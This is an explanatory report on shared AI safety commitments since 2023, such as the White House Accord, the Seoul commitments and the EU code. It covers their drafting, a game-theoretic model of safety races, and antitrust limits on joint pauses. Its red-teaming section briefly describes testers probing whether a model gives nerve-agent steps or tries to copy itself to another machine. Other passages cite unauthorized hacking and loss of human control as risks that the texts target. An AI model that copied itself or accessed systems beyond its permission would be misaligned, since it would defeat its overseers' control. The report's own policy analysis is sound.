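# Shared industry commitments on AI safety: how they are drafted, carried out and enforced

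## What a shared commitment is, and the main ones since 2023

A shared commitment on AI safety is a public text in which several companies make the same promises about how they develop or deploy artificial intelligence. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Each company promises, among other things, to have an independent outside auditor assess whether its internal safety controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: the company runs the controls, an internal team checks them, the outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

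The Accord set no dates, but the companies added some in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each will hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can apparently meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, regardless of when the auditor reports or what it finds.

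In most shared commitments, the companies make their promise to the public at large, so there is usually no counterparty who could sue over it as over a contract. President Trump, who signed the Accord himself, called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. The advantage of six identical promises over six separate press releases is that an observer can ask each company the same question and compare the answers.

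A signatory is a company that has formally accepted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, so the auditor promise does not cover them even though both train their own models. Signatories do not necessarily write the text. The same article cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted it. The White House was the convener, the party that brings the companies together and hosts the result.

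Press reports list the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and either xAI or SpaceX. Both names refer to the same signatory, because Elon Musk signed and his AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord also has a second title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball uses.

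### Terms that recur in the texts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, but drafters have drawn the boundary in different places. The Biden administration obtained an earlier set of promises in July 2023 and published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Where those promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the clause exempted every model on the market at signing, and arguably any later model that only matched the best one already available.

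Legislators have preferred to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets its threshold at 10^26. A count of operations is easier to check than a comparison with rivals' products, but the threshold becomes outdated because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

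Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it cause harm or break its rules. A tester might pose as a chemistry student and try to get the steps for making a nerve agent, or give the model software tools and watch whether it tries to copy itself to another machine. The 2023 signatories promised internal and external red-teaming, with independent specialists taking part for major releases.

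Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who copies them has the model without needing the data, chips and months of work that went into producing it. The developer can't take the copy back or control how it is used. When the White House announced further signatories in September 2023, it described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system". The commitment to protect weights covers only proprietary and unreleased ones, since some developers publish theirs.

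An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or checks its safety controls. The Accord's drafters also used the word "auditor", which suggests a more established practice than currently exists. Financial auditors are licensed, work to published standards, and belong to a profession that has long faced lawsuits. AI evaluation has little of that yet, and the signatories have had to work out for themselves what the promise involves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the company's signature on the Accord and announces that Anthropic has begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. METR will publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

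Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator may not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, is stricter. Under its terms, a frontier company may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control. METR looks like the kind of evaluator the letter was meant to describe. Accenture is a harder case because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, and whether it qualifies would depend largely on what counts as "significant". The Accord is unlikely to settle this, since the whole document has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*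 (2026).

### Four kinds of text

Promises about AI safety appear in four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them, who can change them and what legal force they have. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

A joint pledge is a short list of promises that companies sign together, usually at a government's invitation. The convener and the companies agree on the wording, but it is often unclear who could amend it afterwards. The 2023 White House text, for example, is now in an archive of the Biden administration's website, where pages are labelled "frozen in time". A pledge has no legal force of its own, but a company that breaks a public promise may violate consumer protection law.

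A code of practice is longer and more detailed, and it is backed by a law. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the EU code for general-purpose AI after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission, not the signatories, controls revisions. A company may decline to sign, but the duties in the AI Act still apply to it, and it must then show in another way that it meets them.

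Industry bodies maintain standards, which tend to be technical. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, maintains a specification for attaching a record of origin to images and video. Its members write the specification and can replace it with a new version. Such a standard becomes legally binding only when a contract or law refers to it.

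A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a set level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it, so until recently the framework was no more legally binding than a pledge. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

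One kind of text often leads to another. In Seoul in May 2024, companies signed a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California made such frameworks compulsory for its largest developers. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so that pledge may yet produce something closer to an industry standard. Finding out what a company has to do therefore often requires reading two or three documents together.

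### The main texts since 2023

The table lists the ten texts that matter most for what follows. Several have gained signatories since their launch.

| Date | Text | Convener | Signatories | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government | 7 at launch, 16 by July 2024 | Voluntary |
| September 2023 | Canada's code for generative AI | Canadian government | More than 40 by 2025 | Voluntary |
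| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments | None | Voluntary guidance |
| February 2024 | AI Elections Accord | Companies, at the Munich Security Conference | 20 at launch | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 at launch, 20 later | Voluntary |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China | 17 at launch | Voluntary |
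| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | 26 by August 2025, plus xAI for one chapter | Optional to sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| February 2026 | New Delhi frontier AI commitments | Indian government | A group of Indian and foreign developers | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House | 6 | Voluntary |
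| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | None | Voluntary principles |

The number of signatories is a poor guide to a text's reach. Canada's code has the most, but many of them are banks, consultancies and software firms that use generative AI or build small products on it. The EU's 26 signatories include several firms little known outside their own countries. The Accord has only six, but they include the developers of most of the strongest American models. The mix can also change as more companies join the same text. The first seven companies to sign the July 2023 commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, and a promise about models beyond the industry frontier applied to little of what some of these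 eight did. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

Companies evidently weigh more than the burden of the promises when they decide which commitments to sign. Meta signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord, but publicly refused the EU code, the only one of the ten texts in the table backed by a statute. That pattern fits the suspicion that companies sign whatever requires nothing of them. The pattern for Microsoft and Amazon does not fit it well, since both accepted the EU code and then did not sign the Accord, which is far less demanding. xAI signed only the EU code's chapter on safety and security. A missing signature is weak evidence of what a company does in practice.

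The New Delhi summit produced both the company commitments listed in the table and the New Delhi Declaration, a statement by governments in the series that began with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The declaration does not commit any company to anything, but MeriTalk quotes a passage in which the governments stress "industry-led voluntary measures" and reads it as a change in tone from Bletchley's heavy focus on safety.

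The G7's Hiroshima code and the Dumfries House Principles have no signatories, so neither is strictly a shared commitment. Governments wrote the Hiroshima code and addressed it to developers, who can report on how they apply it through a scheme that the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, has run since 2025. The King brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, in September 2026, and confidential discussions over the following months produced ten principles. Their status is less clear than the code's, because *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes them as agreed with people from six companies but notes that they carry no list of signatories.

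The convener's own statement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), is more careful. It refers to participants from the companies who "contributed to the development of the Principles", and it quotes an OpenAI executive who welcomes them. Neither contributing to a text nor welcoming it amounts to accepting it. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which principles, if any, a company objected to. The principles have no public signatures, but they belong in the table because the press and the public will hold the companies to them.

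Both White House texts refer to future legislation, the 2023 commitments more firmly than the Accord. The Biden administration called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, while the Accord's signatories accepted only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. In the 2023 text, the companies also said they intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so if only a federal law counts, the sixteen companies are still committed to everything they accepted in 2023 and 2024. But the clause names no jurisdiction, and a signatory could argue that the EU's AI Act or SB 53 already covers enough of the same issues to have ended the commitments.

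## Bringing companies together: conveners, motives and competition law

Someone has to invite the companies before anyone drafts a shared commitment. The choice of convener affects who attends, how openly they talk and who maintains the text later.

A government's main advantage is that chief executives accept its invitations, because they want its contracts and are subject to its regulators. An official text can also become more influential after its launch. In December 2026 the US Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on how companies should handle AI under existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the Accord and calls for rigorous internal controls, so prosecutors may end up asking other companies about practices that only six promised. The drawback is that the text depends on one administration, as the archived 2023 commitments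 did. All six signatories of the Accord are American, and a French or Chinese developer would probably hesitate to sign an American president's text.

An industry body has staff who keep working between summits, and its engineers can discuss technical details that wouldn't interest a minister. But its members fund it and choose its subjects, and they tend to choose ones they already agree on. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance and pledged to build and share open tools (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several of those companies already published open models or software, so the pledge probably changed little for them.

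A neutral third party offers companies privacy. At Dumfries House, company representatives could suggest a concession without the press reporting it the next day, and none of them had to appear to give in to a particular government. But the King and the Ditchley Foundation have no power over the companies, and they did not obtain any signatures. A drafter who wants companies to speak candidly before they are asked to sign could use a private convener for the talks and a government for the launch.

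### Why rivals sign

Much safety work is the same at every company. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and months of test design, but a second developer can reuse a good test with little extra effort. News of attacks is also useful to other companies, since one that learns how thieves tried to copy a rival's model weights can promptly check its own systems. Sharing this work is the least controversial reason to sign, and even companies that distrust one another can do it, because each gains from what it receives.

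Companies also share a reputation. A disaster at one developer would bring hearings and new laws for all of them, so careful companies have an interest in how careless ones behave. A shared commitment lets them complain when a rival breaks its promise, but it also lets a careless company display the same pledge as everyone else while spending less on safety. If nobody checks compliance, the commitment can weaken the reputation that a careful company has earned on its own.

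The other two motives, reassuring rivals in a race and keeping legislators away, have received more formal study.

### The race as a game

A company may want to test thoroughly but skip the tests because it expects a rival to skip them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues have studied this problem in a series of mathematical models, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the basic one. Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost *c*, or ignores them and works *s* times as fast. The two divide a fixed market income *b* in proportion to their speed. If ignoring precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, that developer gets 60% of the income when its rival takes them.

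Two careful developers earn *b*/2 − *c* each per round, and two careless ones earn *b*/2 each. When a careless developer faces a careful one, the careless one earns *sb*/(*s* + 1) and the careful one earns *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*. A developer therefore earns an extra *c* + *b*(*s* − 1)/(2(*s* + 1)) per round by being careless, whatever its rival does. On these payoffs alone, spending on safety is a waste, because two careless developers also earn more than two careful ones.

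In the model, the developer that finishes first wins a large prize, but safety is worth having because a careless developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. As an illustration, suppose the prize is worth 100 at the careful pace and 150 at the careless one, because it arrives sooner. Suppose also that careless developers have a 50% chance of disaster, and that the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. The table gives the average payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left.

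| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Careless** | 75 | 37.5 |

Both companies would prefer 50 each to 37.5 each. But each does better by being careless, whether its rival is careful or careless, so both choose carelessness. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

The result depends on the risk of disaster. With these numbers, if the risk is below one third, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, and neither wants an agreement. Between one third and two thirds, they face the dilemma. Above two thirds, a developer prefers to be careful as long as its rival is too, and would race only if it didn't trust its rival to be careful. In that case, a promise without a penalty can help, provided each side can see that the other is keeping it. So part of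 the disagreement over whether voluntary pledges are worthless is about how dangerous the companies themselves believe the race to be.

Real companies don't solve equations before each release, so the models have a population of developers meet in pairs and, over time, copy whichever strategy earns more. Carelessness then spreads more easily than expected from the table. With the same speeds and prize, it wins out at any risk of disaster below about 78%, because careful developers earn nothing whenever they meet careless ones.

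Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a stage before the race when two developers can commit to act safely. Only a developer that breaks its commitment is punished. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later overview of this work, this approach greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had made a commitment, lowered total welfare in some short races because it also held back fast development that was worth the risk.

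The second finding applies less well to real AI development than the first. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's own gains and harms nobody else, and "welfare" means the developers' combined payoffs. But if an AI system helps someone make a pathogen, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the race. Racing is therefore harmless in fewer cases than the model implies, which weakens the argument against general regulation. The argument for penalizing broken promises doesn't depend on the assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer.

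It does depend on somebody noticing the breach. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a company gains 10 by skipping a test it promised to run, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out. If exposure costs the company *F*, the expected cost of cheating is 0.2 × *F*, so a company that cares only about money keeps its word only if *F* is more than 50. That threshold falls to 20 if the chance of detection is 50%, and rises to 200 if it is 5%.

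Better detection can thus make up for weak penalties. This matters for voluntary commitments, whose signatories rarely face much beyond bad press, lost customers and perhaps a consumer protection case. Early detection also helps, because if an auditor discovers the missing test before release, the company loses the gain of 10 as well as its reputation, and the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 50 to 40. But the gain from cheating varies. A company whose rival is about to launch may stand to gain 100 by skipping the test, and then only a penalty above 500 would deter it. Some executives and engineers would run the test anyway because they said they would, and a shared commitment that relies on them should at least make it easy for them to object.

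### Pledges as a substitute for law

Companies may also sign to make legislation look unnecessary. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm, a group of activists who can boycott it and, in one version, a government that may regulate it. Without a regulator, being able to regulate itself hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott in the hope that it gives in. When there is a regulator, the firm restrains itself to pre-empt public rules. On this account, a government that wants a strong voluntary text needs a believable threat of stricter rules.

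The timing of the Accord fits that account. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Six companies signed the Accord two months later. The timing is weak evidence, however, because the same worries could have led to both the bills and the Accord.

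Experiments on environmental policy suggest that voluntary pledges can reduce the demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) studied three groups that often press for regulation: voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told each group about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much government regulation people still wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined.

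In a 2019 article for his business school, Stanford GSB, Malhotra writes that firms may do more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians conclude that "onerous regulations" are unnecessary. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* argues that protection from political pressure benefits the whole industry, so the most efficient arrangement for the firms is to adopt a set of shallow measures together. The same article raises the possibility of a backlash if critics publicly expose the measures as shallow.

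The participation condition is the most useful finding for AI, and the Accord does not meet it. Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers did not sign, so a well-informed voter should not take the Accord as a reason to drop demands for a law. But few voters are that well informed. Researchers tell people in an experiment about participation, whereas most of the public saw headlines about AI giants signing a safety deal with the president. If the impression of full participation is enough to reduce demand for a law, six well-known signatories might reduce it as much as the whole industry would.

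Other differences make the results harder to apply to AI. A single AI developer outside a safety agreement could cause the disaster the agreement exists to prevent, whereas a factory outside a voluntary programme adds only its own share of pollution, and people may understand this difference. Support in a survey also may not translate into votes in Congress. Researchers could study AI directly by showing people real pledges, varying the number of signatories and whether there is an outside auditor, and then measuring support for a specific bill. Until there is good evidence of that kind, it is reasonable to expect a broad AI pledge to weaken support for legislation somewhat, but unwise to estimate by how much.

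People who expect legislation to be clumsy may see a pledge that forestalls it as useful. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

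An agreement between competitors can break competition law even if its purpose is safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies even when companies meet at the White House's invitation. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

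Sharing safety information usually carries less risk under competition law. If one developer tells others about a method for stealing model weights, or publishes a test for dangerous chemistry, the others can build better products and still compete on everything else. The danger is that safety information can also reveal commercially sensitive details. Test results for an unreleased model, for example, reveal what it can do and roughly when it will launch, which rivals shouldn't learn from each other. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models already on the market when they evaluated each other's models in 2025, in one of the best-known joint projects. The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to regulators, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hinder joint work on unreleased systems.

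Sending the information through a third party doesn't necessarily solve the antitrust problem. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the Justice Department recently intervened in two cases about a benchmarking service that collected data from competitors, one of them against turkey producers. A convener who gathers sensitive figures from AI companies needs rules on who sees them and in what form.

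Jointly delaying a product is much riskier, because customers get less, and later, than they would have under competition. The companies would argue that the delay prevents a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the decision may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. If so, even a sincere and well-designed pause could be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees the same obstacle to the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility.

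A company that delays on its own, as Anthropic did with a training run in November 2026, has made no agreement and so faces less risk under competition law. Whether a shared commitment is lawful may therefore depend largely on how the drafters frame it. Each signatory can still decide when to launch if the commitment reads "Each company will test for dangerous biology before release and will publish its own safety threshold", but not if it reads "No company will release a more capable model before June". A common threshold falls between the two, because a rule against releasing any model above a certain level works like a delay once every company reaches that level.

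Companies that work together on AI safety risk being sued. In September 2026, eight days before the Accord, news broke of an antitrust suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even a weak case can make company lawyers reluctant to let engineers talk to a rival.

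### Guidance and a proposed exemption

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. DLA Piper (2026) explains that these set out how to assess the risk of a challenge and created "safety zones" for certain collaborations. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them.

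In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comment for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, agreed that the old guidelines needed replacing. In April he also warned that companies must not break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration", in remarks quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the new guidance yet. The Justice Department's December memo on AI deals with corporate compliance and does not provide that guidance.

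The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would go further and exempt two kinds of conduct from the antitrust laws. Companies could exchange information and assistance about listed AI security risks, in good faith and for that purpose only. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first sent the head of the antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need his approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.

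The conditions are strict in some places and loose in others. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the conduct serving any other. That is hard to prove about a delay that also gives a lagging signatory time to catch up. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance because a hostile state would use the pause to get ahead. But the clause ruling out price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the half of the bill on sharing information. The notice of a joint delay would also stay secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

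The listed risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. The list omits discrimination and political deepfakes, so companies making joint promises on those subjects would still have to rely on ordinary law. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign company trains its own model on answers harvested from an American one. Google and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, endorsed it. The announcement names the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own safety body, as one place where companies could coordinate. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators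 had at one point also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

The request for permission to slow down together has met considerable suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown protects whoever is ahead when it starts. But a company that feared the race would make the same request, so the request alone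 is weak evidence of motive.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. Several pointed out that companies can already describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A cautious convener would request a business review letter before the first technical meeting, keep launch dates and prices off the agenda, and have a competition lawyer in the room.

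## Choosing the policy areas: what the lists cover and leave out

Competition law keeps launch dates and prices off the agenda, but drafters have dozens of other subjects to choose from, including biological weapons, deepfakes and electricity use. Most have started from an earlier list. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the G7's code of October 2023 as building on the White House commitments of that July. The Seoul commitments of 2024 repeat all eight White House commitments in a single sentence. The people who chose the subjects in the summer of 2023 therefore shaped much of what came later.

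### What each list contains

The White House grouped its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. In shortened form, each company promised to:

1. test its models, using its own staff and outside specialists, for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias;
2. share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
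3. protect unreleased model weights against outside thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give people a way to tell whether sound or images come from AI, such as a watermark;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can and can't do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
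8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers the same eight areas with a different scope clause. It also states that a company's responsibilities depend on its role and on what its systems can do. This suits companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which joined in September 2023 and had less reason than OpenAI to test whether a model could copy itself.

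Eight of the eleven actions in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, correspond to the eight White House commitments, and some passages match almost word for word. The other three are to set internal risk management policies, work on international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments also expanded the list of dangers to test for, adding nuclear weapons, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

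The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further on severe dangers and grouped the promises under three outcomes: managing risk, accountability and transparency. To manage risk, companies promise to assess their models, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't stay below the thresholds, and to keep improving their methods. The one commitment on accountability covers roles and resources inside the company. The two on transparency are to publish how the company carries out the other commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

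The EU code of practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter commits signatories to fill in a standard form about each model for regulators and for the businesses that build on it. The copyright chapter commits them to respect machine-readable opt-outs when collecting training data from the web, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models but contains ten of the code's twelve commitments, including writing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Under this chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

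The six Chinese commitments cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. In the New Delhi list, companies make only two promises: to share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Canada's code is organised around six principles (accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness). The AI Elections Accord deals only with deceptive AI content about candidates and voting.

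The internal controls are the most detailed of the Accord's four layers. According to Mascellino, they should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. The internal team that checks the controls and the board committee must both make sure the company fixes any problems found.

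The ten Dumfries House Principles are much broader. The New Statesman (Ghana) article *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) reproduces their headings. They describe AI as an engine of human progress that must serve human beings and the environment. They also state that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power should be accountable, and that humans must remain answerable for decisions when the stakes are highest. They are meant to hold offline as well as online. Under them, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, people should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and it should expand fulfilling work and education.

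### Nine areas compared

The table compares six of the lists. An area gets a "Yes" if the text gives developers something definite to do about it, even if the wording is soft or conditional. "Partly" means the text mentions the area without a definite action, or calls for something close to it. The last column counts only the "Yes" entries. The Accord column is based on Mascellino's summary, and the Dumfries House column is based on the headings and on press accounts of the detail beneath them.

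| Area | White House 2023 | Hiroshima | Seoul | EU code | Accord | Dumfries House | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4 |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Sharing of information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 4 |
| Responsible research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 3 |
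| Public reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 4 |
| Labelling of AI-made content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| Protection of children | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | 0 |
| Governance inside the company | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Beneficial uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | 3 |

Judging by its headings, the Chinese list would add one to the count for each of testing, research, public reporting and governance. The New Delhi promises mostly fall outside the nine areas.

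Some entries are weaker than they look. Seoul's "Yes" for labelling and for beneficial uses rests entirely on the sentence that repeats the 2023 commitments. The EU code gets a "Yes" for public reporting because signatories publish summaries of their safety documents where that helps to deal with systemic risk, but they send the full documents to the AI Office. The Accord gets only "Partly" for testing because it covers monitoring a model during training, which is not quite the same as promising a test before release. A more generous coder could give all six lists credit for testing and for governance.

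The zero for children is the most surprising result, since hardly anyone opposes protecting them. The 2023 White House text includes "protecting children" in a list of things companies "commit generally" to do, and the Hiroshima code gives it as an example of a research topic. The EU code lists child sexual abuse material among the further risks that signatories should consider. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) cites a Politico report that the detailed text under the Dumfries House headings mentions children's particular need for protection from manipulation. None of these passages specifies what a developer should do. A specific commitment might be to test, before release, how a chatbot responds to a fourteen-year-old who talks about self-harm, and to publish the results.

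President Trump asked Congress to prioritize child safety in AI legislation, puresource-news reported, but the Accord he signed does not appear to mention it. The companies and the White House may have expected a law to deal with the subject, but a reader could not tell this from the Accord.

### What "responsible research" commits a company to

In most of the lists, responsible research means studying the dangers of AI. The 2023 signatories promised to prioritize work on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to advance research on how models reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. The Hiroshima code adds subjects such as democratic values, disinformation and intellectual property, and it encourages companies to share what they learn. Neither text sets a budget or a minimum number of staff, so a company with one small team working on fairness could plausibly say it had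 kept the promise.

The Seoul commitments add a more practical duty for companies to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether their safeguards work. A company that cannot measure whether its model helps with bioweapons, for example, cannot tell whether the model has crossed a bioweapons threshold. The EU code has no separate promise to do such research, but it calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, so some of them will have to develop better ones. Under the New Delhi commitments, supporting research partly means giving other people data. An economist studying job losses, for instance, may learn more from real usage figures than from a company's paper on fairness.

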